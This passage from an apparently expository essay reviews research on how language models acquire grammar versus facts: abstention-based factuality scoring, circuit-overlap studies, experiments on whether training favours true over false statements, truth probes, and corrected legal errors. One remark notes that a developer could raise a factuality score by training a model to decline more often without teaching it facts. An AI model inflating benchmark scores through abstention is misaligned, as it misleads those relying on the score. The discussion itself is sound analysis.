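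Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. So Carbon ranked first, despite fewer correct answers, because it declined many questions it would have got wrong.

A low rate of wrong answers doesn't by itself show knowledge. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that aren't correct, including partial answers and abstentions. On the test's earlier edition, it found the lowest rate, 1%, in a model with only a billion parameters.

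Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored slightly above 0. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on that first edition. The October edition dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so scores from the two editions aren't directly comparable.

Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* takes the opposite approach to abstention and encourages models to guess. Epoch, a research organisation, runs 1,000 questions from Google's cleaned-up version of SimpleQA and reports only the percentage answered correctly. When it asked the questions without instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch has told models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for errors, which cut the average share of questions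 declined from 15% to under 1%.

Epoch's method comes closer than the Artificial Analysis score to measuring how many facts a model can retrieve. The Artificial Analysis score is more useful for deciding whether to rely on an answer, but a developer could raise it by training a model to decline to answer more often, without teaching it any new facts.

### Comparing the circuits behind ten tasks

If a model uses separate mechanisms for grammar and facts, researchers should be able to find the difference inside it. Hanna and colleagues looked for it in five open base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, OLMo and a Qwen model. They used five formal tasks and five functional ones. The last column gives the range of accuracy across the five models.

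| Task | Type | Example and expected continuation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Formal | The keys on the cabinet → are | 92–98% |
| Pronoun agreement | Formal | Maria said that → she | 98–100% |
| Polarity items | Formal | The customer that the managers liked has → never | 98–100% |
| Category words | Formal | Roses are a type of → flower | 97–99% |
| Plurals of invented words | Formal | one trult, two → trults | 86–93% |
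| Indirect objects | Functional | Alice, shopping with Bob, gave water to → Bob | 55–79% |
| Tracking objects | Functional | Box F contains the → apple (stated earlier) | 42–99% |
| Coloured objects | Functional | What colour is the textbook? → orange (stated earlier) | 55–100% |
| Later years | Functional | The war lasted from 1842 to 18 → 43 or later | 87–100% |
| Capital cities | Functional | France, whose capital, → Paris | 93–97% |

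A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to do a task. To find one, the researchers ran the model on a normal input and on a corrupted version, such as "The key on the cabinet" for "The keys on the cabinet". They estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the difference and kept the most important ones. They then fed the corrupted activity through every other connection and checked whether the circuit still gave the original answer. Its faithfulness is

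F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the full model's performance, m_∅ is its performance on the corrupted input, and m_C is the circuit's performance. For agreement, performance is the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular ones. For example, with invented scores of 0.8 for the full model, −0.7 for the corrupted run and 0.6 for the circuit, F is 1.3/1.5, or 0.87. The researchers took the smallest circuit whose F reached 0.85 for each task. On average, these circuits contained between 0.7% and 3% of a model's connections.

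They first measured overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number of distinct connections across both. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11. They then measured cross-task faithfulness by testing how well one task's circuit performed another task.

| Pair of different tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
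|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Formal circuits overlapped little with functional ones, as the brain analogy predicts. But they also overlapped little with one another, so the models have no obvious counterpart to a single language network. Nearly all the overlaps were still larger than would be expected between two random circuits. Much of what the circuits shared was general-purpose processing blocks called multilayer perceptrons, all of which appeared in every circuit. Excluding the connections common to every circuit reduced the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

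The researchers found that the circuits for functional tasks generally didn't contain grammar circuits, even though the tasks are presented in words. They also tested two tasks that don't involve grammar, plain arithmetic (on Llama 3) and copying random tokens. The circuits for these two tasks overlapped with formal ones by 0.09 on average, about as much as the other functional circuits did.

The formal–functional division appeared only in cross-task faithfulness. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own group. The division was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of connections. They give some weight to cross-task faithfulness because it reflects how much each connection matters, while overlap counts all connections equally. But one formal circuit typically recovers only 11%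 of the performance on another formal task, which is too little to suggest a shared grammar module. The study also covers only ten tasks, and another faithfulness threshold might change the results.

The capital-city results are the most relevant to factual content. The circuit for naming a country's capital had an overlap of 0.43 with the circuit for the reverse task, naming the country a city is the capital of. In cross-task faithfulness, those two tasks grouped together, apart from both the formal tasks and the other functional ones. These models seem to recall a capital quite differently from how they track what is in a box, although "functional competence" is a useful label for both tasks.

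In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested seven open models on 67 grammatical patterns from BLiMP, each represented by pairs of sentences. For each pattern, they picked the 1% of a model's internal units that responded most differently to the two sentences in a pair. Different types of agreement shared 15% to 23% of these units with each other, but only 6% to 8% with other grammatical patterns. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 patterns.

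Switching off the units for a pattern lowered accuracy on it by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for randomly chosen units. The loss ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek to 20.9 in Gemma, so the evidence that models rely on these units for the pattern is much stronger in some models than in others. Hanna and colleagues argue that methods like this one can pick out neurons with unusually high activity, and that switching off such neurons damages a model whatever their function. Kryvosheieva and colleagues partly answer this with a control in which they shuffled the labels on grammatical sentences. The units they found with shuffled labels had almost no consistency.

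### What a gap between the scores can show

Llama 70B got 97.7% of the Dutch agreement pairs right, and Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the factual questions right. Because these scores come from different models, the difference between them doesn't measure the gap between form and content. Even if one model had taken both tests, a gap might come from separate mechanisms for language and facts, more training signal for language, or a harder test of facts.

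The tests differ greatly in difficulty. BLiMP offers two choices and favours pairs that people agree on. SimpleQA requires the model to produce the answer itself. Its original questions had to be difficult for GPT-4, and later filtering partly favoured ones that newer models also missed. Few people could answer many of them from memory.

Hanna and colleagues found that their models named the right capital, an easy fact, 93% to 97% of the time, about as often as they chose the right verb form. The test of capitals was also stricter, because the correct city had to be the model's top prediction, while the right verb form only had to score higher than the wrong one. The models did worse on plurals of invented words, which is a formal task. Models are therefore not always better at grammar than at facts, but they are when the facts are rare.

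We would expect this pattern because learning a common grammatical construction reduces the training loss far more than learning a rare fact. *BLiMP-RO* (2026) provides some direct evidence about linguistic form. Small models were trained on different amounts of Romanian text, and their grammatical accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount. The improvement persisted when the number of training updates stayed the same, so it came from the extra text and not just from longer training.

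Frequency doesn't fully explain what models learn, however. The construction in "Surprising though I know it may be" appeared only 58 times in a corpus of 7 billion sentences, yet Mahowald and colleagues cite evidence that models are sensitive to it. Presumably a model can combine what it has learned from similar, more common constructions, but it can't work out a person's birthday this way. Common sense is another problem, because people seldom write down what everybody already knows.

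*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) followed one model through its training. The model began to write well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens into training, while its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning followed a different trajectory. This difference is consistent with the training data providing unequal signal about language and facts, but separate learning mechanisms could also produce it.

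Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, came closer to separating the explanations by using the same kind of test to measure how the same training affected style and facts. They continued next-token training of GPT-2 XL and two LLaMA 2 models on up to a million biomedical abstracts. They also had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts, changing only the topic, the style or the facts each time. Comparing a model's loss on an original and its rewrite showed how much more probability it gave to, say, an academic style than a casual one, or to true details than false ones.

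The models quickly learned to prefer the academic style and the biomedical topic, especially in the first few tokens of a text, where 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts were enough. These two preferences accounted for most of the fall in loss. Facts accounted for a small part, and the models learned them slowly and fairly evenly across the whole text. When the researchers trained only a few hundredths of one percent of LLaMA 2 7B's parameters, the model learned style and topic about as well as before but far fewer facts.

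This suggests that one training procedure can produce a large gap simply because abstracts share a style but differ in their facts. A model can pick up the style with one small adjustment but needs many to learn the facts. The comparison is imperfect because the models had probably seen academic prose before, and because style isn't the same as grammar. Some of ChatGPT's false versions were also oddly worded. One replaced "immature myeloid cells" with "inexperienced femoral cells", which a model could reject without knowing any medicine.

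Separate mechanisms are the weakest explanation for the gap. Mahowald and colleagues suspect that models would use language better if they divided the work as the brain does. But in Hanna and colleagues' models, the circuit for capitals is already largely distinct from the grammar circuits, and the models still get capitals right. Good recall is therefore possible with separate circuits, and sharing circuits wouldn't guarantee it. A more direct test would be to switch off the units a model uses for grammatical agreement and check whether it can still name capitals.

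### Whether these models model only language

Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, argues that a model should be tested on whether it has mastered the relations within its text, not on whether it connects its words to the world. He follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as everything people say and write and thought that frequency of use governs it. On this view, a grammatical rule is a very frequent pattern and an exception is a rare one. Most words get their meaning from their relations to other words, so a model can use "justice" correctly by mastering its links to "law", "fairness" and "crime".

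A related position holds that a model only ever predicts words. Van Dijk and colleagues give Murray Shanahan's account as an example. According to Shanahan, someone who asks a model for the capital of the Netherlands is really asking which word is likely to come next, given the patterns in the training text. On this view, "Amsterdam" is a likely next word, and we don't need to credit the model with any knowledge of geography.

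Van Dijk and colleagues reply that this describes the training objective but leaves out what the model learned to meet it. To predict "Amsterdam", a model may represent how the parts of the sentence fit together and how the city relates to the country. They don't claim that the model therefore understands or thinks. They also caution that it is hard to separate thought from skill with language using a test written in words, since a model may be using some verbal link between question and answer.

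Factual recall is strong evidence against the narrow version of the language-only claim, that a model learns how sentences are formed and nothing about the facts they state. Zucchet and colleagues' models were in roughly that state before they could match cities to people. A model that stayed in that state could complete "France, whose capital," with a city, but it would have no basis for ranking Paris above other cities. Hanna and colleagues' models do rank Paris higher, and the same small circuit stops favouring Paris when France is replaced by Italy.

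A model's ability to recall facts doesn't contradict Borchmann's broader version. If language is everything people have written, it includes the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", and a good model of language will reproduce it. A model that has learned only language in this sense can therefore still have facts, because it has learned whatever people wrote, including their mistakes. Questions about capital cities can't test whether a model states the truth where people usually write something false, because nearly everything people write about capitals is correct.

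## Testing whether training favours true statements over false ones

To test whether training favours true answers or just common ones, researchers need a corpus in which true and false answers to the same question appear equally often.

If a corpus gives true and false answers equally often, the best possible predictor would give the true answer a probability of one half. Real models predict less well than this, and their deviations might favour true answers. Correct solutions to maths problems all follow from a few rules, while careless slips have little in common. A model with limited capacity might learn the rules without fully learning the slips, which would give true statements an advantage because they are easier to compress.

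### Solving each problem once correctly and once wrongly

Krestnikov tested this idea in the same single-author preprint that the earlier calculation about scattered errors came from. His main corpus contains 5,000 maths problems, each with one correct worked solution and one wrong one. He trained small transformers (3.5 to 86 million parameters) from scratch on this corpus, so they had no other source of mathematics.

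One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, and the correct answer is 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain random slips, such as a last step that gives 2x + 11. In another, the wrong solutions to problems of the same type all follow one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, which gives 2x + 5 here.

The usual test is pairwise. It compares the probabilities a model gives to the correct solution and to one wrong solution, and counts how often the correct one gets the higher probability. When errors in the corpus are random, 50% is the wrong baseline for chance, because a model can beat it without favouring the truth. For example, if half the solutions in the corpus are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten wrong answers, a model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.05, so it scores 100%.

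Krestnikov instead lists every wrong answer that his error generator could have produced and computes

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrongₙ))

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. A model that copies the frequencies scores 50% however many forms the errors take, so a higher score means that the model favours the correct answer more than its frequency alone would predict.

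Models with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random. The pairwise test on the same models gave 87.4%, which overstated the advantage over 50% about fourfold (37 points instead of 9). The share was almost the same, 59.4%, with a second corpus in which each problem appeared only once, with either a right or a wrong answer.

The smaller models' results are harder to interpret. On the main corpus, the correct answer's share was only 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 44.1% at 26 million, although pair accuracy stayed well above 50%. Low shares needn't mean that a model favours errors. When Krestnikov trained the smallest model on a similar corpus with no errors, the correct answer's share was still only 64.1%, because the model hadn't learned the mathematics well. On the second corpus, the correct answer had an advantage from 12 million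 parameters upwards, so 86 million is the only size at which the advantage appeared on both corpora.

The correct answer had no advantage over answers from a single false rule at any model size. Its share on the main corpus was between 43.5% and 48.8%. It fell below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. On the second corpus, its share was 50.1% at 86 million parameters.

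The false rule also lowered accuracy more than random errors did when the models wrote out answers. With greedy decoding, the 86-million-parameter models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of 500 problems, while those trained on the false rule solved 35.5%. Some of this gap must arise because random errors split their probability among different wrong answers, so the gap doesn't measure how far training favours truth.

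The loss does not reward even the nine-point advantage over random errors. The best possible predictor of that corpus would score 50%, so the models gained those nine points by fitting the corpus imperfectly, and a model that fitted it better could in principle lose them.

### Errors that a model can predict

Random errors are both varied and unpredictable. To find out which property matters, Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on multiplication problems. He scored the correct answer against the same set of possible wrong answers each time, but changed how he picked the wrong answer that went into the corpus.

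In the most predictable version with varied errors, the last digit of one number in the problem selects an offset from a table of ten, and the wrong answer is the true product plus that offset. If the offset for the digit 7 is 3, for example, the corpus's wrong answer to 27 × 14 is 381 instead of 378. A model can learn this lookup. It is harder to learn when the offset depends on two digits, and no model learned a version in which it depends on the sum of all the numbers in the problem.

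The table gives the correct answer's share of the probability. A share of 50% (or at most 51.3%, after a small correction) means no advantage. A dash means there was no run of that size.

| How the corpus picks the wrong answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| By the sum of all the numbers | 56.1 | 54.8 | – | 53.2 | 54.6 |
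| By two digits | 48.6 | 49.2 | – | – | – |
| By one digit | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| By one false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the model couldn't predict the error. This held across a sevenfold range of model sizes, with no sign that larger models did better.

At 474 million parameters, the correct answer was still more probable than the specific wrong answer that the corpus would have used, with about 65% of their combined probability. The 43–45% shares therefore don't show that the models favoured the predictable falsehood. Together, the two figures imply that the correct answer got about 43% of the total probability, the expected wrong answer about a quarter, and other wrong answers about a third. The model had evidently only partly learned the lookup, and it may also have become less confident in the arithmetic.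 Krestnikov can't separate these explanations, because he saved only ratios of probabilities and deleted the models. He also notes that the problems in the random and predictable corpora weren't identical.

### Wikipedia text and three withdrawn claims

Krestnikov ran a similar test on real prose by replacing names and numbers in Wikipedia paragraphs. When each name always had the same replacement, each paragraph had only one false version, so a pairwise test was fair. The models gave the true paragraph the higher probability in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not favour true paragraphs over false ones.

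With random replacements, the true paragraph received the higher probability about 70% of the time. This doesn't show that training favours truth, because a model that merely copied frequencies would have ranked the true paragraph higher in nearly every comparison. A typical paragraph had eight places to change, and each could change in many ways. An attempt to recover an exact measure used paragraphs with a single name, each with almost 2,800 possible replacements on average. Even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia put only 5.6% of the probability on the true name, so the measure couldn't detect anything in these paragraphs.

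In a separate series of corpora, the false rule stored between 1 and 64 constants. The single-constant case is an exception to the pattern, because the correct answer's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and higher in smaller models, even though this too was one consistent false rule. Nobody yet knows which property of the rule made the difference. In another experiment, the problems included checks that linked different areas of mathematics, and models gave the correct solution the higher probability in 60.5% to 70.9% of pairs despite a consistent false rule. Krestnikov measured only pair accuracy there.

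The series with 1 to 64 constants was meant to show that compression explains the advantage of true statements. If it does, that advantage should grow as the false system takes longer to describe. It seemed to grow when the correct answer was compared with one sampled error, as the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. Against all possible errors, however, its share fell slightly, from 55.6% to 51.3%. In an experiment with up to ten competing false rules, pair accuracy likewise rose by 32 points while the correct answer's actual share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%.

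The current version of the paper therefore withdraws three claims from the first: that the advantage grows with the length of the false system's description, that consistent errors do worse than chance, and that the effect appears at every model size. The title, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, still implies that compression causes the effect, but compression is only the motivation for the experiments, which don't measure it as a mechanism.

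The surviving result also has limits. A 413-million-parameter model with an older design reached only 51.2% against random errors, so part of the advantage may depend on architecture. The billion-parameter models were trained on less than half of their corpus, in a single pass. Every clean measurement comes from formal mathematics, where researchers can list all the possible errors, which they can't do for most of what people write.

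### How popular falsehoods win

Real corpora seldom contain equal numbers of true and false answers. When Krestnikov increased the share of false solutions that followed a consistent rule, the models' preference for them rose quickly. With 60% false solutions, his smallest model gave the false solution the higher probability in 72% of pairs, and with 80% it did so in 90%.

Random errors had to be more numerous to do the same harm. With four different wrong solutions for every correct one, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 36.1% of the probability, well above the 20% expected from frequency alone. The correct answer was also still more likely than most of the individual wrong ones, with pair accuracy at 76%.

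A popular misconception is more like the false rule than the random slips, because people who hold it give the same wrong answer. This was the idea behind TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2022. They reported that the larger models of that time were generally less truthful. The natural explanation was that models that imitate human writing better also imitate human mistakes better.

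That early pattern doesn't hold generally. In the later tests by Chuang and colleagues, the largest LLaMA model did better than the smallest on truthful and informative answers, and Sun's post-trained version of Llama 3 scored higher still. TruthfulQA is now mainly of historical interest because its questions and answers have been public for years, so a high score may show only that a model has learned the answers.

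### Style and source as clues

Misconceptions and corrections often appear in different kinds of writing. In the earlier hypothetical example of reference works and forum posts, a model could lower its loss by learning which kind of text tends to give which answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested in *Formality is Favored* whether models also apply this kind of clue to new facts.

Researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of details, covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. One set appeared in one style, such as newspaper prose, and the other in a different style, such as that of a novel. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on both sets equally often, then checked which details the model gave the higher probability in short, plain sentences. Comparing the two probabilities is fair because each set had exactly one value for each of a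 person's details.

| Comparison | First kind favoured, birth dates (%) | First kind favoured, all details (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 80.1 | 63.9 |
| Newspaper over social media | 77.6 | 60.7 |
| Scientific report over novel | 75.5 | 61.8 |
| Scientific report over social media | 76.0 | 59.1 |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 74.5 | 59.5 |
| Newspaper over scientific report | 48.3 | 50.3 |

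The model favoured the formal text even when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so it wasn't just matching their style. Pythia-6.9B favoured newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time. Two Chinese models showed the same preference, but less strongly. Within the Pythia family, larger models favoured newspapers more strongly.

Li and colleagues suggest that style matters because models learn which features of a text go with agreement with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they opened some biographies with a phrase attributing them to one of two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, they added plain biographies that mostly agreed with one group. They then looked at other people, each described by only two texts, which disagreed. The model favoured the newspapers that had been in the majority for the first set of people, and did so more strongly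 when that majority was larger. It could also learn a pattern in which low-numbered issues of a single periodical agreed with other texts and high-numbered issues did not.

The same method changed which style the model favoured. The model no longer favoured newspaper biographies over novel biographies when other texts supported both equally, and it favoured the novels when they had nine times as much support.

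This is probably how much accurate information gets its advantage in a mixed corpus, since careful writers tend to agree with one another and to spell correctly. But the experiment manipulated agreement with other text rather than truth, as every biography was fictional. A model trained on a corpus full of well-edited propaganda would learn to favour that kind of text. Li and colleagues also worked only with fine-tuning on artificial data, so they haven't shown directly that pretraining creates the preference in this way.

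*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) hypothesizes that models group writers with shared features into personas, and that a persona can help a model distinguish true statements from false ones in contexts it hasn't seen before. For example, an encyclopedia editor and a science reporter might belong to the same persona. If a new passage sounds like them, the model can predict that it will be accurate, even on a different subject.

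### Why it can pay to work out whether a passage is truthful

A model may not need differences in style to learn to separate true statements from false ones. Somebody who writes that the Moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, whatever their prose is like. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If so, a model that has detected one falsehood can better predict the next statement.

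The size of the improvement can be calculated for an artificial corpus. Each example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "the capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are chosen at random from a long list.

When ρ = 0.5 and the model has already learned the correct attributes, it can only give the correct second attribute a probability of about 0.5 and spread the rest over the list if it ignores the first pair. If it checks the first attribute against what it has learned, it can distinguish truthful examples from random ones. This saves one bit in either case, because the model can raise the probability of the correct second attribute from 0.5 to 1 in a truthful example and double the probability of every attribute on the list in a random one.

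For other values of ρ, the saving is −log₂ ρ bits in truthful examples and −log₂ (1 − ρ) bits in random ones. As the list gets longer, the average saving approaches

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

The saving is 1 bit at ρ = 0.5, about 0.72 bits at 0.8 and only 0.08 bits at 0.99. These figures assume that whether one statement is true perfectly predicts whether the next is. In real writing, truths and falsehoods surely cluster more loosely, so the saving is smaller, but a model can make it each time one statement follows another.

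The calculation also shows why a model would need to learn facts before it could track whether a text is truthful. It can't detect that a passage gives the wrong capital for France until it has learned which city to expect.

### A toy model that separates true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer transformer on this corpus and worked out how it makes the distinction. After the subject, the model adds a component to its internal activity for the attribute it predicts. After the actual attribute, it subtracts a component for that attribute. If the two attributes match, the components cancel and the total activity is smaller.

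The next step in the model, layer normalisation, rescales all activity to a standard size. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the activity has size 2 after a true pair and size 3 after a false one, and that both include a fixed component of size 1. After rescaling, the fixed component is 0.50 for the true pair and 0.33 for the false one, so a simple threshold can separate true pairs from false ones. The rescaling also makes the component that predicts the second attribute larger after a true pair, so the model is more confident after a true statement than after a false one. The researchers prove that no such threshold exists in the toy model without the rescaling.

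This kind of threshold is a linear truth signal, a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones. Li and Kim found a corresponding direction for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

A similar one-layer model, with all its parameters trainable, learned in two phases on a corpus of 512 subjects in which 99% of the examples were truthful. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorised the correct attributes. At this point it gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even after a false first pair, so it had stored the facts but was not using the first pair's falsehood to predict the second attribute. The linear signal appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model began to lower the correct attribute's probability after a false first pair.

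Raising the share of truthful examples to 99.9% delayed the signal but didn't prevent it. With no false examples, the signal never appeared in the fully trained model, which makes sense because H₂(1) is zero. The two phases also occurred in somewhat larger transformers trained on pairs of English sentences, again either both true or both false.

### Whether truths cluster in real text

All this depends on whether true statements in real text tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this using MAVEN-FACT, a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked how certain each mentioned event was. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual rate was 0.09%, about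 twice as high.

False mentions cluster only weakly. By these figures, finding one false mention in an article raises the chance that another is false from about 2% to about 4%, so the other is still almost certainly true.

The labels are also a doubtful measure of false statements. In this style of annotation, "certain-false" normally marks an event that the article presents as not having happened, such as a merger that fell through, so an accurate article about a failed negotiation could contain several. The corpus therefore shows that reports of non-events cluster, not that lies or mistakes do. It seems plausible that mistakes cluster too, but a corpus of fact-checked claims would be better evidence.

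### Truth signals in pretrained models

Tests on existing language models give the hypothesis more support. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B sentences about the languages people speak, preceded by either true or false sentences of the same kind. After two false sentences, the model assigned the correct language about 4.5 times less probability than after true ones. The model may be inferring that the text is unreliable, or it may simply be continuing the pattern of the recent sentences. This comparison alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

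A linear classifier could separate true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and last layers. The researchers then shifted the model's activity along the direction from false to true in one layer, which they had chosen using preliminary tests. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after misleading sentences, so the direction has some effect on the model's output.

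They also followed Pythia-6.9B through its training. The model completed 24% of the test facts correctly by step 3,000 and 87.5% by the end. Over the same period, a linear probe's score for detecting whether the preceding sentences were true rose from 0.59 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The model's extra uncertainty after false sentences more than doubled. As in the toy model, it kept growing after recall had begun to level off, but the phases overlapped heavily. They found no sign that layer normalisation produced the signal in Pythia. The toy model shows one way a truth signal can arise, but large models may well produce it differently.

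How far such signals generalise is still disputed. In their experiments with English sentences, the researchers trained small models on one relation at a time, such as where people work, and left generalisation between relations to later work. Reviewing other studies, they describe the signal as fairly robust for simple facts that come up often. But they also cite Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's 2024 finding that the direction can shift when a sentence contains a negation, and a 2025 paper by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, which suggests that the direction may partly reflect features of the dataset used to find it. A classifier that separates "Paris is the capital of France" from "Rome is the capital of France" may therefore be of little use on a disputed claim about diet or a long argument with one bad step.

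A model's internal truth signal influences what it writes but does not determine it. Ravfogel and colleagues cite experiments by Kenneth Li and others in which shifting a model's activity along a truth direction moved its answers towards the truth. They also cite a 2023 study by Kevin Liu and colleagues in which a model's output sometimes disagreed with its internal signal.

The theory predicts some of that disagreement. In the artificial corpus, detecting falsehood lowers the loss because it helps the model predict further falsehoods. Training therefore rewards a model for recognising an unreliable passage and continuing it unreliably. A truth signal learned this way helps the model imitate text, and a developer who wants truthful answers has to get the model to use that signal for something other than imitation.

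A deeper reason for caution about the word "truth" is that, in the artificial corpus, the true attribute is by definition the one that usually appears with a subject in the training text. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the signal in pretrained models as tracking consistency with the majority of training examples. What most texts say about Paris and France is also true, but if 70% of texts repeat a misconception, a signal of this kind would presumably classify the misconception as true and the correction as false.

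### Errors that institutions have corrected

A harder case is an error that an institution publishes and later corrects in the same formal style. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, studied such errors in European Union law. For example, the French text of Directive 2002/15/EC originally required certain records to be kept for "at least one year", and a later notice changed this to two. Gracia could test 2,082 corrections in a public legal dataset, and 95.5% of the corresponding passages still contained the error.

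He then asked five models, with 7 to 235 billion parameters, 59 questions whose answers depended on a serious correction, without giving them any documents to consult. In 57% of cases, the models gave neither the erroneous nor the corrected version. When they did give one, it was the erroneous version 45% of the time (uncertainty range 31% to 60%). The largest models did no better than the smallest.

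In a second test, the models saw the two passages side by side and had to choose which one was correct and in force. They chose the corrected passage 53.4% of the time, and telling them which law it came from made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. A general truth signal that could identify the right version of a law should have shown up here, but the wording of "one year" or "two years" gives little indication of which is correct.

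Formal style can't help in these cases, and it may do harm with retracted research. Gracia estimates that a public collection of scientific papers used for training contains about 12,200 retracted ones. For 79% of them, the collection contains no mention of the retraction. A retracted paper still reads like a scientific report, the kind of text that LLaMA-2 favoured over social media.

The study doesn't prove that the models got their wrong answers from these datasets. When Gracia compared a model trained on legal text with the model it was built from, the legal model favoured the erroneous passages no more than the original did. The models may never have seen either version of some laws, and the study had no control questions about passages that had always been correct. An AI model made nearly all the judgements, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measurement tool.

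In a final variation, each passage came with its date and a label identifying it as the original text or the correction. The four larger models chose the corrected version 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest, Mistral 7B, chose it 65% of the time. The labels were in the prompt, so it remains unknown whether adding them to the training text would have the same effect.

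## Judging whether coherence is evidence of truth

"One year" and "two years" fit the rest of the EU directive about equally well, so a lawyer couldn't find the misprint just by checking that the text made sense. Philosophers call the general problem the isolation objection. Statements can all support one another and still be false, as in a well-made detective novel, because support is a relation among the statements, while truth depends on something outside them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* also describes a related objection, that any coherent system of beliefs could have an equally coherent rival that contradicts it.

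People still often rely on coherence as evidence of truth, and in 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained why that can be reasonable. He called statements "congruent" when each is more probable if the others are true. His example is a group of rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. A witness who is lying or mistaken could tell any of a huge number of stories, so several such witnesses would hardly ever tell the same one by chance. Their agreement is therefore evidence that they are telling the truth.

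### Two sources that name the same birthday

Suppose two sources each give a date for the same woman's birthday. Each is right with probability r and, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the other 364 dates. If neither influences the other, they are both right with probability r², and they are both wrong but name the same date with probability (1 − r)²/364. So when they agree, the probability that the date is right is

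r² / (r² + (1 − r)²/364)

If each source is right half the time, this comes to 99.7%. The table shows how much that figure depends on the assumptions.

| The two sources | Each right alone | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 99.7% |
| Independent but poor | 10% | 82% |
| Both guessing | 0.27% (1 in 365) | 0.27% |
| One always copies the other | 50% | 50% |
| One copies the other a tenth of the time | 50% | 84% |
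| Independent, but half of each source's errors name the same wrong date | 50% | 80% |

Before any reports, the odds that a particular date is right are 1 to 364. A source that is right half the time names the right date with probability 1/2 and any particular wrong date with probability 1/728, so its report multiplies the odds by 364 and makes them even. A second independent report of the same date, from an equally reliable source, raises them to 364 to 1. A guesser is as likely to name any particular wrong date as the right one, so the odds stay the same whether one guesser names the date or a thousand do.

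Lewis accepted this limit, holding that reports with no initial credibility gain none by agreeing. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement among independent witnesses would point to the truth even if nobody had reason to trust them beforehand. Michael Huemer in 1997, and Olsson more generally in 2002, proved that Lewis was right, provided that the reports influence each other only through the fact they report and that each report alone leaves the probability unchanged. Huemer later rejected both conditions and proposed others under which agreement among individually worthless reports can help, though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he did not show that it must.

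Agreement is also weaker evidence when there are fewer ways to be wrong. If two independent sources are each right 70% of the time, an answer they agree on is right 84% of the time for a yes-or-no question and 99.95% of the time for a birthday.

### More coherence doesn't always mean more truth

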